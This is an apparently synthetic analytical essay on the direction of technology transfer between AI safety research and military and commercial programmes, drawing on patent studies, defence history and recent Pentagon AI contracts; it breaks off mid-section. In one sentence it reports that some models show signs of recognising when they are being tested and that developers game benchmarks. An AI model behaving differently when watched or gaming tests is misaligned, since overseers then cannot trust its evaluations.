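# Does AI safety research feed military and capability programmes, or draw on them? Judging the direction of technology transfer

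## Background: spin-off, spin-on and three kinds of AI safety research

AI safety research is work whose stated aim is to make artificial intelligence systems behave as intended, or to detect when they do not. Companies that sell AI models do some of it, and universities, non-profit groups and government institutes do much of the rest. Researchers publish many of the resulting techniques, tests and findings, so others can use them, such as a company that wants a chatbot more people will pay for or a defence ministry that wants a model its officers will trust. Safety researchers also draw on commercial and military programmes. They study models that companies built for profit, and defence agencies have paid for research into how AI systems reach their conclusions.

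The main direction of transfer matters to both researchers and funders. If safety research mostly supplies weapons and products, someone who entered the field out of fear of autonomous weapons, or of a race towards ever stronger systems, may be helping to build the thing they fear. A funder should then weigh the possible harm of each grant. If safety research mostly draws on work that others did for other reasons, armed forces and companies would lose very little if that researcher stopped, and the funder should worry more about who controls the supply of models, tools and money.

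Defence economists have long asked a similar question about technology transfer between armed forces and civilian industry, and their vocabulary is a useful starting point.

### Spin-off, spin-on and dual use

Spin-off is technology developed for defence that people then use in civilian products or research. The internet is the familiar example. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA and now DARPA, paid for a network that would let distant research sites share information. DARPA's own history, *ARPANET* (2020), dates the first signal, from the University of California, Los Angeles to the Stanford Research Institute, to 29 October 1969. To let the network survive the loss of any one machine, the engineers used packet switching, which cuts a message into pieces, sends them by whatever routes are open and reassembles them at the far end. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, working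 for the agency, then began the common rules (TCP/IP) that let separate networks exchange data. Commercial email arrived in 1989, and by 1995 commercial services had grown so much that the National Science Foundation shut down its own backbone. The technology also returned to military use in the 1990s, when DARPA set about adapting internet applications for the battlefield, where fixed towers and routers make easy targets.

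It is harder to say how much military funding benefited the civilian world. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* concedes that the internet might have emerged without ARPA, since scientists in several countries were experimenting with similar technology, but says the funding gave it a great boost. The counterfactual effect of the funding is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and knowing where a technology originated is not enough to determine that difference.

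Spin-off also does not happen by itself. In *Dual Use Technology*, a US Air Force colonel's review of the literature and of policy, Bailey (1993) called the classic concept of spin-off flawed because little technology had moved without substantial human involvement. In that concept, the military pays for risky work and firms later use the results at little further cost to the government.

Spin-on, which some studies call spin-in, is the military use of technology developed for civilian purposes. Weapons such as the Shahed 136, an Iranian attack drone that Russia also builds and launches at Ukraine in large numbers, rely heavily on commercial electronics, including small parts that export controls had long treated as low-risk. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) describes what Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons through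 their supply chains, found in the wreckage of 20 of these drones. Investigators could identify the brand of more than 1,400 components, and all but 15 of those came from companies based outside Russia and Iran. One power converter left a Chinese manufacturer in January 2023, and investigators recovered it from a drone in Ukraine that April. Hayes reports no evidence that the manufacturers knew of the military end use before the sale. Many safety researchers worry that they too could contribute to a weapon without meaning to.

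The dependence varies by weapon. In one Russian Kh-69 cruise missile, almost half of a sample of 466 components were Russian-made. In a newer and larger count, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had identified 5,816 foreign-made components in 202 Russian weapon systems by early August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). That count comes from one side in the war, and foreign components are not necessarily civilian, but it fits what the field investigators saw.

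Dual use is the broader term. *Beyond Spinoff* (Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992), which reappraised the old model, defined it as "technology that has both military and commercial applications", and the US Congress wrote a similar definition into law the same year. A technology can meet this definition without ever having been transferred between military and commercial use. Writers on AI often use the term more loosely, for anything that can serve both good and harmful ends. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), for example, calls alignment methods (techniques for making an AI system follow human intentions and values) dual-use because governments and companies can use them for censorship and manipulation. Its cases are about control of information, and a technique that helps a censor does not necessarily have a military use.

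During the Cold War the usual story was spin-off, but afterwards many analysts came to think that the balance had tipped towards spin-on. Spending figures help explain why. US defence research and development fell from 36% of the world total in 1960 to 3.1% in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021). Federal research spending more than doubled in real terms over the period, but spending by American business and other countries grew much faster. In the 1990s the Clinton administration tried to work with this trend through its Technology Reinvestment Project, a plan to develop commercial technologies critical to the military. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* warned that political pressure made it hard to stop defence needs from displacing commercial ones.

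*System-on-System Competition in Defense Innovation* (Dew and Lewis, 2022) describes a broad consensus that dual-use technology has become more important to the military over two decades, relative to major weapons systems. It also says that the Pentagon depends on the makers of this technology, while they generally do not depend on the Pentagon. Its example is the semiconductor industry, which had revenue of about $433 billion in 2020, compared with roughly $300 billion for the six largest defence contractors combined. Revenue indicates where research happens, but it is only weak evidence of what passed between the civilian and military sectors. Patents are slightly better evidence, and they also show a large civilian share. *Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms* (Acosta, Coronado and colleagues, 2020) found that 93.7% of the patent applications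 it counted for big defence firms were purely civilian.

### Preference learning, interpretability and evaluations

A language model first learns to predict how passages continue, using an enormous body of text. At that stage it writes fluently but makes a poor assistant, and may well respond to a question with more questions. The next stage is preference learning, in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some later variants replace much of the human judging with a written set of principles. The same procedure can teach a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or to follow a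 party line, depending on what the judges prefer. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" for this reason.

Interpretability covers methods for finding out what inside a model produces its behaviour. A modern model is a neural network, made up of numbers, often billions, that training has set and nobody has labelled. Its developers can read every number and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. In a typical study, researchers record the network's internal activity as it processes different texts and look for a pattern that appears whenever, say, the text mentions a city. They then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see how the output changes, because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Safety researchers hope to catch faults that don't show in a model's behaviour. The same methods are useful to an engineer with a misbehaving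 product and to an officer who wants to know why a system identified a vehicle as hostile. DARPA lists Explainable AI among its programmes, which seeks tools that explain how AI systems reach conclusions, partly to build trust in them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The most common kind is the benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a benchmark that grades models on software tasks by how long the same tasks take a human professional, from seconds to hours. Other evaluations include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task, such as planning an attack, when they have the model's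 help. Developers and regulators use the results to make major decisions, including whether to release a model. However, laboratory scores predict real-world behaviour poorly, and some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

Evaluations also have uses beyond safety from the start. A safety team can use a test of how well a model finds flaws in software as a warning, and a military cyber unit can use the same test to choose which model to buy. Developers can also treat the test as a target. Casper and Mindermann observe that new capability benchmarks regularly appear and that developers then improve on them, game them and exhaust them.

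### Two boundaries and four flows

The question in the title crosses two boundaries, and arguments about it often run them together.

One distinction is between safety and capability. A capability gain is an increase in what an AI system can do, or in how useful it is to those who deploy it, whatever the purpose. Casper and Mindermann confine their agenda to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which leaves room for research that does both. They also name worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little oversight), and say that progress on them enables innovation as much as it protects. By the definition above, a safety technique that gets more agents into use produces a capability gain, even if it makes no agent cleverer.

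The other boundary is between civilian and military. A military gain is an increase in what armed forces or intelligence services can do, or in what they are willing to deploy. The boundary was easier to see when military products, such as missile guidance units, were plainly different from civilian ones, such as word processors. General-purpose models have blurred it. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, customers can adapt such models to military uses, and leading companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI have lifted their initial bans on military use. Smaller states that could never afford to build a model can now license one. People also cross the boundary. The US Army has appointed senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, a data-analysis company, to a new innovation corps.

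The two boundaries are independent. An army that checks whether its target-recognition software fails in fog is doing safety research, and most work on stronger AI is civilian. Proof that a technique reached a software company therefore does not prove that it reached a weapon. Treating the boundaries separately gives four flows to look for. A transfer here means one community's documented use of an idea, tool, dataset, person or sum of money that came from another.

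| Flow | What an instance would look like |
|---|---|
| Safety to capability | A company uses preference learning to make its chatbot more useful to paying customers |
| Capability to safety | A safety researcher studies a model that a company trained in order to sell it |
| Safety to military | A defence ministry chooses between models with a test that safety researchers designed |
| Military to safety | A defence agency pays for research into why a model behaves as it does |

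The terms "spin-off" and "spin-on" cover only two of the four flows in this table. A transfer from safety research to the military is usually a kind of spin-on, and the reverse is usually a kind of spin-off. Defence economists had no particular reason to study the other two flows, in which both parties are often civilian and sometimes work for the same company. A technique can also pass from a safety team into a commercial product that an army then buys. How much responsibility the original researchers bear for the army's use of it depends on the rules for recording a transfer, and on whether the army would have got something as good without their work.

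### Three rival answers

One view is that safety work mainly flows outward, into stronger products and to people the researchers would not have chosen to help. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give the reasoning. An AI system that does not do what its operators want is dangerous, but it is also a poor tool for a would-be dictator, who cannot rely on it to carry out a plan. Making it obey removes that obstacle. They accept that some ways of aligning a system need not raise the risk of misuse, but argue that many current techniques plausibly do. They are writing about hypothetical future AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task, and say only that a milder form of the same tradeoff might exist for present systems. Their argument is conceptual and does not rest on a count of actual transfers.

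Ball and Hackemann come closer to a documented case. China's internet regulator reportedly requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is refusal training used for censorship, but it does not establish that the regulator or the companies took the method from safety researchers, and it involves no armed force.

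A second view is that safety research mainly receives, relying on models, methods and money that other people produced for other purposes. This seems plausible at first. Casper and Mindermann organise much of their agenda around specification, validation and verification, which they take from systems engineering, and they note that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. A small field beside a very large one will probably take more from it than it contributes, but it can still contribute something important, and preference learning is the obvious candidate.

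The third view is that the categories overlap too much for there to be one answer. When one round of training makes a model both more willing to follow instructions and more likely to refuse dangerous ones, it is hard to separate the safety research from the product work.

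## How to define a transfer and record its direction

What one counts as a transfer can largely determine the result, as a Pentagon study from the 1960s shows. Teams of specialists took 20 weapon systems and other military equipment, including the Polaris missile, and traced what was new in each back to the research behind it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes 710 research events, each consisting of a novel idea and the work that first tested it. The Department of Defense had directly financed about 85% of the new knowledge in the weapons. Including indirect funding, through work that defence contractors financed from earlier contracts, brought the share to about 95%. But only 61% of the events were aimed at the requirements of a specific system. The rest may still have had a less specific military purpose,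 so the military share depends on whether one classifies research by its funding or its purpose.

The study's teams also looked only at work done after the Second World War, although some basic research done with no application in mind took 20 years or more to reach a weapon. An earlier starting date would presumably have given civilian science more of the credit.

A count of transfers to and from AI safety research depends on similar decisions about what was transferred, where it came from and what counts as receiving it.

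### What moves

Transfer studies usually distinguish what is transferred from the parties and the channel. In *Technology Transfer Research and Evaluation*, a review for US government laboratories, Bozeman (2013) separates the agent that passes something on, the medium, the object and the recipient. He warns that the object is surprisingly hard to separate from the people who make and use it. Users also adapt what they receive, and after enough changes it is unclear whether a technology has moved or a new one has appeared.

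In AI, the thing transferred may be an idea, code, a dataset, a member of staff, money or a buyer's requirement. Ideas probably matter most and are the hardest to trace, because two groups can arrive at the same one independently. Outsiders can compare copies of code and datasets, but counting only these misses engineers who read a paper and write their own version. Staff carry know-how that nobody has written down. Project Hindsight found that the movement of science into technology, and of technology into weapons, relied heavily on personal contact. Money is easy to date and add up, though a payment alone does not show what the payer got for it.

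A requirement is a kind of idea, but it deserves its own label because it often travels in the opposite direction to the technology. In Project Hindsight, more than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. A letter published by Senator Warren's office describes a recent example, a Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 under which the department would contract only with AI companies that offered their models for "any lawful use". A company that changes its model or its terms to comply has taken a requirement from the military, even though the product goes to the military.

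Many deals involve several of these objects at once. The simplest way to record such a deal is to give each object its own entry, with its own direction.

### What fixes the origin

*Technology Transfer Model* (Bar-Zakay, 1970) defined technology transfer as using information in a context other than the one it was developed for. The definition is useful only if we can identify the original context, and there are three ways to do that.

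One way to judge direction is by the researchers' aim. This suits the subject because safety research is defined by its stated aim, and it keeps the focus on the people whose responsibility is in question. But researchers can easily tailor a stated aim to their audience. A researcher applying to a defence agency will stress military relevance, and may describe the same project to a charity as protection against dangerous AI. What researchers wrote when they did the work is better evidence of their aim than what they said after someone else had found a use for it.

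Government statisticians prefer to classify research by the funder's purpose. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to measuring research spending, gives the example of a defence ministry that pays for research on fuel cells to power remote military sites. The manual classifies the project as defence because that is its primary objective, even though its content is engineering and energy. Budgets are public in many countries and appear early, and the manual notes that the people who perform research are the least likely source of information about its primary objective. But the manual is meant to document government policy. Someone who wants to know what a group of researchers contributed has less reason to put the funder's purpose above the researchers' own. A single label also hides mixed motives, as when a government backs an aircraft mainly for military reasons but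 also hopes for exports and benefits to civil aviation.

The remaining option is to classify a technique by its first use, which requires no guess about anyone's motives. This works tolerably well for general methods that nobody developed with one application in mind. But it credits whoever moves fastest. If a company put a safety team's technique into a product before the team had finished testing it, the technique would count as commercial in origin. This approach would also miss any first use that was kept secret.

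Analysts should use a piece of work's aim to judge whether it began as safety research, and should also record its funder. If the aim and funder point to different communities, the record should include both classifications. Analysts should rely on the work's first use only if its aim and funder are both unknown.

### What counts as receipt

A technique can reach people without changing anything they do. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) divides the use of research into six stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. They range from researchers sending their results to practitioners to practitioners applying and extending those results. In a survey of 1,129 Canadian social scientists, the main barriers lay between sending nothing and sending something. The scale is useful for studying transfer because it separates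 attention from action. However, the researchers were reporting on their own influence, and they can't easily know whether an official read a report and understood it.

Defence laboratories have reason to use a stricter definition. Landree and Silberglitt's *Application of Logic Models to Facilitate DoD Laboratory Technology Transfer*, from the RAND Corporation, proposes that a transfer from a Pentagon laboratory succeeds only if it leads to a product that soldiers could use or that could change military operations. The technology may pass through several intermediate customers first. Under this definition, a paper that a contractor reads but never uses is not a successful transfer, however often other people cite it.

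Bozeman describes a much lower standard, "out-the-door", which is met once something leaves the organisation that produced it. Under it, the originator isn't blamed for what happens later, but activity counts as success whether or not anyone benefits. For AI safety research, a four-level scale can cover both whether the research left its originator and whether anyone benefited from it.

| Rung | What the evidence must show |
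|---|---|
| Cited | The recipient mentions the work |
| Adopted | The recipient uses the idea, code, data or other object in its own research, development or testing |
| Deployed | The recipient relies on it in a working product, system or routine procedure |
| Decisive | Without it, the recipient would have had no comparable result, or a later or clearly worse one |

A citation is recorded but is not by itself a transfer, because a transfer requires use. Adoption is the lowest level that counts as a transfer, and it is the right level for asking whether two communities exchange anything. Deployment matters more to a researcher who fears contributing to a weapon. Only the highest level concerns the counterfactual effect, and it requires evidence about the recipient's alternatives. Heavy use of a method does not prove that the method was decisive, since an army may use one test every day when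 four others would work equally well.

Landry and colleagues assume that each stage builds on the one below. That can't be relied on here, because an intelligence agency can deploy a technique without citing the paper that describes it. A record should therefore give the highest stage that the evidence supports, even without proof of the lower ones.

### Three meanings of "dual-use"

Calling a technique "dual-use" doesn't remove the need for these decisions, even though its direction may seem to matter little if it serves both sides. Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, points out in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) that people use the term in three senses and often mix them up.

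In the first sense, a technology is dual-use if people can use it, by itself, for good or for harm. Steiner's example is nuclear technology, which can be used for electricity or bombs. In the second, common among alignment researchers, a technique is dual-use if it advances both alignment and capabilities. In the third, research is dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. Steiner pictures research as a tree of technologies, each of which makes others easier to reach, with different versions of superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) at the far end. A technology is good if having it would improve the chances of reaching a beneficial version first, and bad if it would reduce them.

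A simple trick that makes a chatbot resist prompts designed to confuse it is dual-use in the first sense, because it would protect a propaganda bot as well as a medical one. It is also dual-use in the second sense, because it makes the model safer and the product better. But Steiner observes that many such tricks serve present applications and are not meant for designing far more capable systems. If the trick contributes nothing to those systems, it is not dual-use in the third sense. A theorem about how neural networks generalise could be dual-use only in the third sense. Nobody can do much good or harm with the theorem alone, but later designers of both safe and dangerous systems might need it.

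None of the three senses establishes that a transfer took place, and neither does the older military-and-commercial definition. The first sense can be judged from the technique and the second from experiments on models, but the third depends on a forecast of what other people will build. None of the three is specific to military use.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a defence agency funds an interpretability project at a civilian university, and the researchers say they want to catch faults in AI systems before the faults hurt anyone. An army then uses the finished method to check its target-recognition software, and an independent safety group adopts it too. If we classify the project by its aim, the army's use is a transfer from safety to military, while the safety group has only learned from other safety researchers. If we classify it by its funder, the army's use is not a transfer, because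 the military funded the method, but the safety group's use is a transfer from military to safety, or a spin-off. Someone who goes by aim will therefore conclude that safety research feeds the military, and someone who goes by funder will conclude the opposite from the same facts. The grant belongs in a separate entry, as money passing from military to safety under either rule.

In the next case, a developer uses a safety training method to make a model refuse less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. So the document is evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI supplied one.

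A developer that agreed to make a model refuse less for an army might use preference learning and have the judges reward compliance where they had once rewarded refusal. If safety researchers devised that method to make models decline dangerous requests, using it for an army would be a transfer from safety to military. The result would be the opposite of what the researchers wanted, but their aim determines only where the method originated. The developer could instead leave examples of refusal out of the training data, which would give the army a similar model without transferring a safety method. A lower refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of a transfer unless we know how the developer achieved it. The army's requirement is a separate flow, from the military to a commercial developer, and becomes a flow from military to safety only if safety researchers take it up in their own work.

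The hardest case is a safety-minded company that sells a general model to an army. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic presents AI safety as central to its purpose, but safety is not the aim of everything its staff do, so the whole award does not count as a transfer from safety research to the military. Anthropic trains its general models to be capable and to sell, as its competitors do. The sale of one is therefore mainly spin-on from commercial capability work to the military, which is not one of the four flows that involve safety research. A safety technique inside the model may merit a separate entry if someone can identify it and show that the army relies on it.

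The contracts behind these awards also provide for an exchange of information in both directions, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies could receive benchmark datasets for defence uses and briefings on missions and threats. They were to give the Pentagon briefings on model performance, exercises in forecasting the risks of future models and, in Google's case, seminars on responsible AI. The forecasting may well draw on safety research, in which case it is the best candidate here for a flow from safety to military. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies. If Khlaaf is right, the Pentagon may be receiving forecasts that are called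 safety research but contain little of it. The datasets would be a flow from military to safety if a safety team used them, but otherwise they would only help with product development.

### What each kind of evidence can and cannot show

Citations are easy to collect, but they show only that an author knew of a work, or wanted to seem to, not that the author adopted it. Authors cite papers to be polite, to disagree or to fill out a survey of the field. Landree and Silberglitt suggest recording who cites a laboratory's papers, but they then ask which of the citing works led to a component or system that a soldier might use.

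Patents also cite earlier work, and these citations have legal consequences because an applicant has to distinguish the new invention from earlier ones. *Measuring Spillover Effects from Defense to Civilian Sectors* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2020) lists several gaps in this record. Young technologies may have few patents, many innovations are never patented, and applicants sometimes cite a patent for its historical importance rather than because they built on it. Governments can also keep defence patents secret. These gaps matter for AI safety, where researchers often release a technique as a paper or as code.

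Funding acknowledgements are good evidence that a piece of research received money, but they rarely state the sum or the funder's reason for paying. The named funder may also be an intermediary. The OECD manual notes that budget money can pass through several agencies, and that the final recipients may subcontract part of the work. Nor does an acknowledgement show whether the funder used the result.

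Software dependencies are more direct evidence of use. Most programs list the outside packages they need to run, so if a company's public code lists a safety group's evaluation package, the company has probably adopted it. But a package may stay on the list after engineers stop using it. The list also omits code that a firm has copied into its own files or rewritten, and outsiders cannot inspect the private programs of companies and armies.

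Contracts are the best public source for requirements and promised payments, but they are hard to obtain. The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's AI deals, many of them heavily redacted. Even an official release can be unreliable, as the refusal clause shows. The newspaper had asked only for final documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document containing the clause was the signed version. Hours later the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and eventually said that it was not the final text. Even a genuine contract records only what the parties promised, so it doesn't prove that anyone sent a dataset they were permitted to share, or that a supplier received the full $200 million allowed by a contract's ceiling.

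Staff moves can reveal transfers of know-how that is never written down. Riebe and colleagues examined the LinkedIn career histories of 513 current and recent employees of three German arms companies. About half, 257, had held only defence jobs over ten years, and they had changed positions less often (3.24 times on average) than those who had worked mostly in civilian firms (4.61 times). Riebe and colleagues take this as a sign that little knowledge passes from defence to civilian industry. The evidence is suggestive, but they could not measure how much knowledge any move transferred, and did not know what share of the companies' employees used LinkedIn. Career data can also miss much of the transfer in AI. An OpenAI contract amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, and The Intercept quotes language that allows their deployment to "warfighting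 support settings". These engineers would bring know-how to the armed forces without changing employer.

Classified use may leave no public trace. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says the use of AI in warfighting has been subject to "minimal transparency". Suppliers can also be unaware of how their tools are used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

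Secrecy also hides some flows more than others. A university that takes defence money will often acknowledge it in print, while an army that uses the university's method has no reason to disclose it. A count of public evidence will therefore tend to make safety research look more like a receiver, and less like a supplier, than it is. Guessing at the hidden flows would be just as wrong, so where the evidence runs out, the entry should be "unknown" rather than "none".

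### A record form

Each transfer gets one row. The "Flow" column records one of the four flows, or two if the aim and the funder imply different ones. "Highest rung shown" is cited, adopted, deployed or decisive. The last column records what the evidence would miss even if the transfer were larger than it appears.

| What moved | Giver and recipient | Origin by aim | Origin by funder | Flow | Highest rung shown | Evidence | What the evidence could miss |
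|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | | |

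## What patent, citation and spending studies found about defence and civilian technology

Tracing transfers one at a time gives detail but no totals, so economists who study defence have mostly turned to patents, because each patent names its owner, carries codes for its technical field and lists the earlier patents it builds on. These economists disagree about whether more technology flows from defence to civilian use or the other way. Much of the disagreement comes from how they calculate the totals, and anyone counting what AI safety research gives and receives would face the same problem.

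### The older case studies

The older evidence consists mostly of case histories, many of which cast doubt on the idea that military technology spreads easily. *Beyond Spinoff*, as summarised by Schmid (2017) in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, makes the fullest case. It argues that civilian firms respond to their customers, replace products every few years and manufacture in volume, whereas military suppliers work to a fixed requirement, keep a product in service for decades and make few copies. Secrecy rules and export controls keep knowledge inside the defence sector, and military performance requirements push prices beyond what civilian buyers will pay. Elaborate accounting rules also discourage new firms from entering the sector.

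Robin Cowan and Dominique Foray argued in 1995 that a technology has the most potential for both military and civilian use early on, while engineers are still experimenting. In *Patents and Dual-use Technology*, Acosta, Coronado and colleagues (2018) cite this argument alongside the economist David Mowery's point that civilian and military requirements often diverge as a technology matures. They also mention an exception, an advanced battery in the Netherlands whose potential for both uses emerged late in its development. Richard Samuels described a different kind of exception in *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994), a history of technology and security in Japan. Japanese companies made weapons and civilian goods side by side, and Samuels argued that this let know-how pass in both directions.

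Mowery also distinguished three ways defence spending can help civilian industry. It can pay for university laboratories and train researchers, provide a market for new products, and produce inventions that civilians then use. Patents are useful mainly for studying the inventions.

Case histories are useful for explaining how a transfer happened, but not for estimating how often transfer fails, because writers tend to choose famous successes such as satellite navigation and the internet.

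### Citations by 71 defence firms

Acosta and colleagues tried to count technology transfer in both directions. They collected 106,181 patent applications that 71 of the world's largest arms-producing firms filed at the European Patent Office between 2002 and 2011. Using the patents' technical codes, they classified a patent as military if it had only military codes (mainly those for weapons and ammunition), civilian if it had no military codes, and mixed if it had both kinds. They found that 93.76% were civilian, 2.28% military and 1.08% mixed. The rest lacked the information needed to classify them.

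The applications made about 241,500 citations to earlier patents, of which 96.27% went to civilian patents and 2.75% to military or mixed ones. The researchers measured spin-off as the share of citations to military or mixed patents that came from civilian patents, which was 738 of 6,638, or 11.12%. They measured spin-on as the share of citations to civilian patents that came from military patents, which was 375 of 232,561, or 0.16%. They concluded that spin-off was much more intense than spin-on.

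A few firms account for much of both totals. Raytheon, an American missile and electronics company, made 218 of the 738 spin-off citations. Raytheon and the German arms maker Rheinmetall together made 157 of the 375 citations in the other direction.

Acosta and colleagues then examined which firms made more of these citations. Firms with greater military technological capability, measured as military patents per dollar of arms sales, tended to make more in both directions, as did American firms. The estimates imply that American firms made about six times as many spin-off citations and nineteen times as many spin-on citations as otherwise similar firms from other countries, though with only 71 firms in the sample both multiples are very uncertain. Larger firms made more spin-off citations but not clearly more spin-on citations. Civilian technological capability made no clear difference to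 either.

They interpret this in terms of absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. On this view, a firm that is good at civilian technology may still lack the skill to use military knowledge, or to fit civilian knowledge into a weapon. That is plausible, but the spin-on result partly follows from how spin-on is measured. A firm can cite civilian work in a military patent only if it has military patents, so firms with many tend to score higher whatever their skill.

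### Dividing by what chance would produce

At face value, the figures of 11.12% for spin-off and 0.16% for spin-on mean that spin-off is about 70 times as intense. Most of that gap would appear even if inventors ignored whether earlier work was military or civilian.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patents, 950 are civilian and 50 are military. Each cites two earlier patents, picked at random from a pool with the same mix. The civilian patents make 1,900 citations, of which 5%, or 95, go to military patents. The military patents make 100 citations, of which 95%, also 95, go to civilian patents. The two flows are equal, but the method above gives a spin-off rate of 95%, because civilian patents made 95 of the 100 citations that military patents received. It gives a spin-on rate of 5%, because military patents made 95 of the 1,900 citations that civilian patents received.

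Dividing the observed number of citations by the number expected by chance corrects for this. A result of 1 means that inventors cite across the boundary between defence and civilian patents as often as they would if they ignored it. The published tables do not show how many citations each type of patent made, so the calculation below assumes that each type's share of the citations made equals its share of the patents.

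| | Spin-off | Spin-on |
|---|---|---|
| Citations received | 6,638, by military or mixed patents | 232,561, by civilian patents |
| Share expected from the other side | 93.76%, from civilian patents | 2.28%, from military patents |
| Expected number | about 6,220 | about 5,310 |
| Observed number | 738 | 375 |
| Observed divided by expected | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The gap falls from about 70 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, but the smaller figure depends on how many citations military patents are assumed to make. Rheinmetall owns more of the military patents than any other firm in the sample, and its applications made only about 1.2 citations each, against an average of 2.28 across all the firms. If military patents in general make half as many citations as the average, the expected spin-on figure halves, its ratio rises to about 0.14 and spin-on becomes the stronger direction, so these data aren't enough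 to determine which direction was stronger.

Inventors at these firms cited patents across the military-civilian boundary, in either direction, only about a tenth as often as chance would predict. Some of this is due to subject matter, since a rifle patent will naturally cite other rifle patents. A better calculation would compare patents within the same technical field. Still, the low ratios fit the description in *Beyond Spinoff* of two largely separate systems.

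### Larger patent samples

Schmid tested whether military inventions spread less than civilian ones. The sample contained 17,735 patent families from the 35 organisations that filed the most military patents between 2006 and 2010. A family groups the filings for one invention in different countries. Schmid identified 2,112 of the families as military, using categories that specialists assign by hand instead of the official codes, which put an electronic dart game from Sega in the weapons class.

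Schmid counted how many later patents cited each invention and adjusted for its filing year, its technical breadth and the number of countries where its owner sought protection. Military inventions received about 3% fewer citations than similar civilian ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. When American patents were excluded, they received about 10% fewer, which was still not statistically significant. Schmid suggests that military funding may favour technologies that are useful in many industries, and that this breadth compensates for secrecy and other barriers.

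This does challenge the standard view, but it provides little evidence about the direction of transfer, because Schmid did not separate military from civilian citers. A missile patent cited by five later missile patents counts as having spread, even if the technology never left the defence industry.

*Investigating the capabilities and the competitiveness of the EU* (Caviggioli, De Marco and Scellato, 2020), a study for the European Commission's research centre, used one dataset to measure technology transfer in both directions between defence and civilian fields. It covered 10 million patent families from twelve large patent offices, excluding China's, for 2002 to 2015. It classed a family as defence if it had a military code, contained military keywords or belonged to a company that earned at least half its revenue from arms. This gave 85,034 defence inventions, or 0.9% of the total.

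The defence firms leaned towards military knowledge, although 96.27% of their citations went to civilian patents. Firms citing at random from a pool like this one would have cited civilian patents about 99% of the time.

Caviggioli and colleagues counted a civilian invention as spin-on if at least one later defence patent cited it, and a defence invention as spin-off if at least one later civilian patent cited it. About 1.5% of civilian inventions counted as spin-on and about half of defence inventions as spin-off, but there were four times as many cases of spin-on. The researchers tried to correct for the unequal numbers of civilian and defence patents by dividing each percentage by the number of patents that could have cited the inventions. The adjusted rate was 3.6 times as high for spin-on as for spin-off.

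That correction does less than it appears to. The 1.5% is already a count divided by the number of civilian patents, so dividing it by the number of defence patents gives a count divided by both. The 50% is also divided by both, in the opposite order. Since the two counts then have roughly the same denominator, their ratio has to be close to the original four to one.

The study also counts each invention only once, however many later patents cite it. A military invention that 50 civilian firms built on therefore counts the same as one that a single firm mentioned in passing. Spin-off cannot exceed 85,034 cases, the number of defence inventions, and about half of those had already qualified. Millions of civilian inventions could still become cases of spin-on. The study is good evidence that military inventors draw on a wide range of civilian work, but weak evidence that they draw on it more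 heavily than civilian inventors draw on military work.

The study also found that the share of civilian inventions cited by a defence patent within five years fell slightly, from 1.6% for inventions of 2002 to 1.3% for those of 2009. Military patents also came to cite military fields more often, with the share rising from 14.2% in 2002–2008 to 17.2% in 2009–2015. Both trends run against the common view that armed forces were relying increasingly on civilian technology. One explanation the researchers offer is that defence companies had brought civilian expertise in-house, in some cases by buying the firms that had it. The data end before the present generation of AI models.

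### Defence money and private research

Patents can't show what would have happened without military spending. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) comes closer to an answer, although it studies spending rather than inventions. It examines whether government-funded research and development (R&D) replaces research that companies would have paid for anyway or leads them to spend more of their own money.

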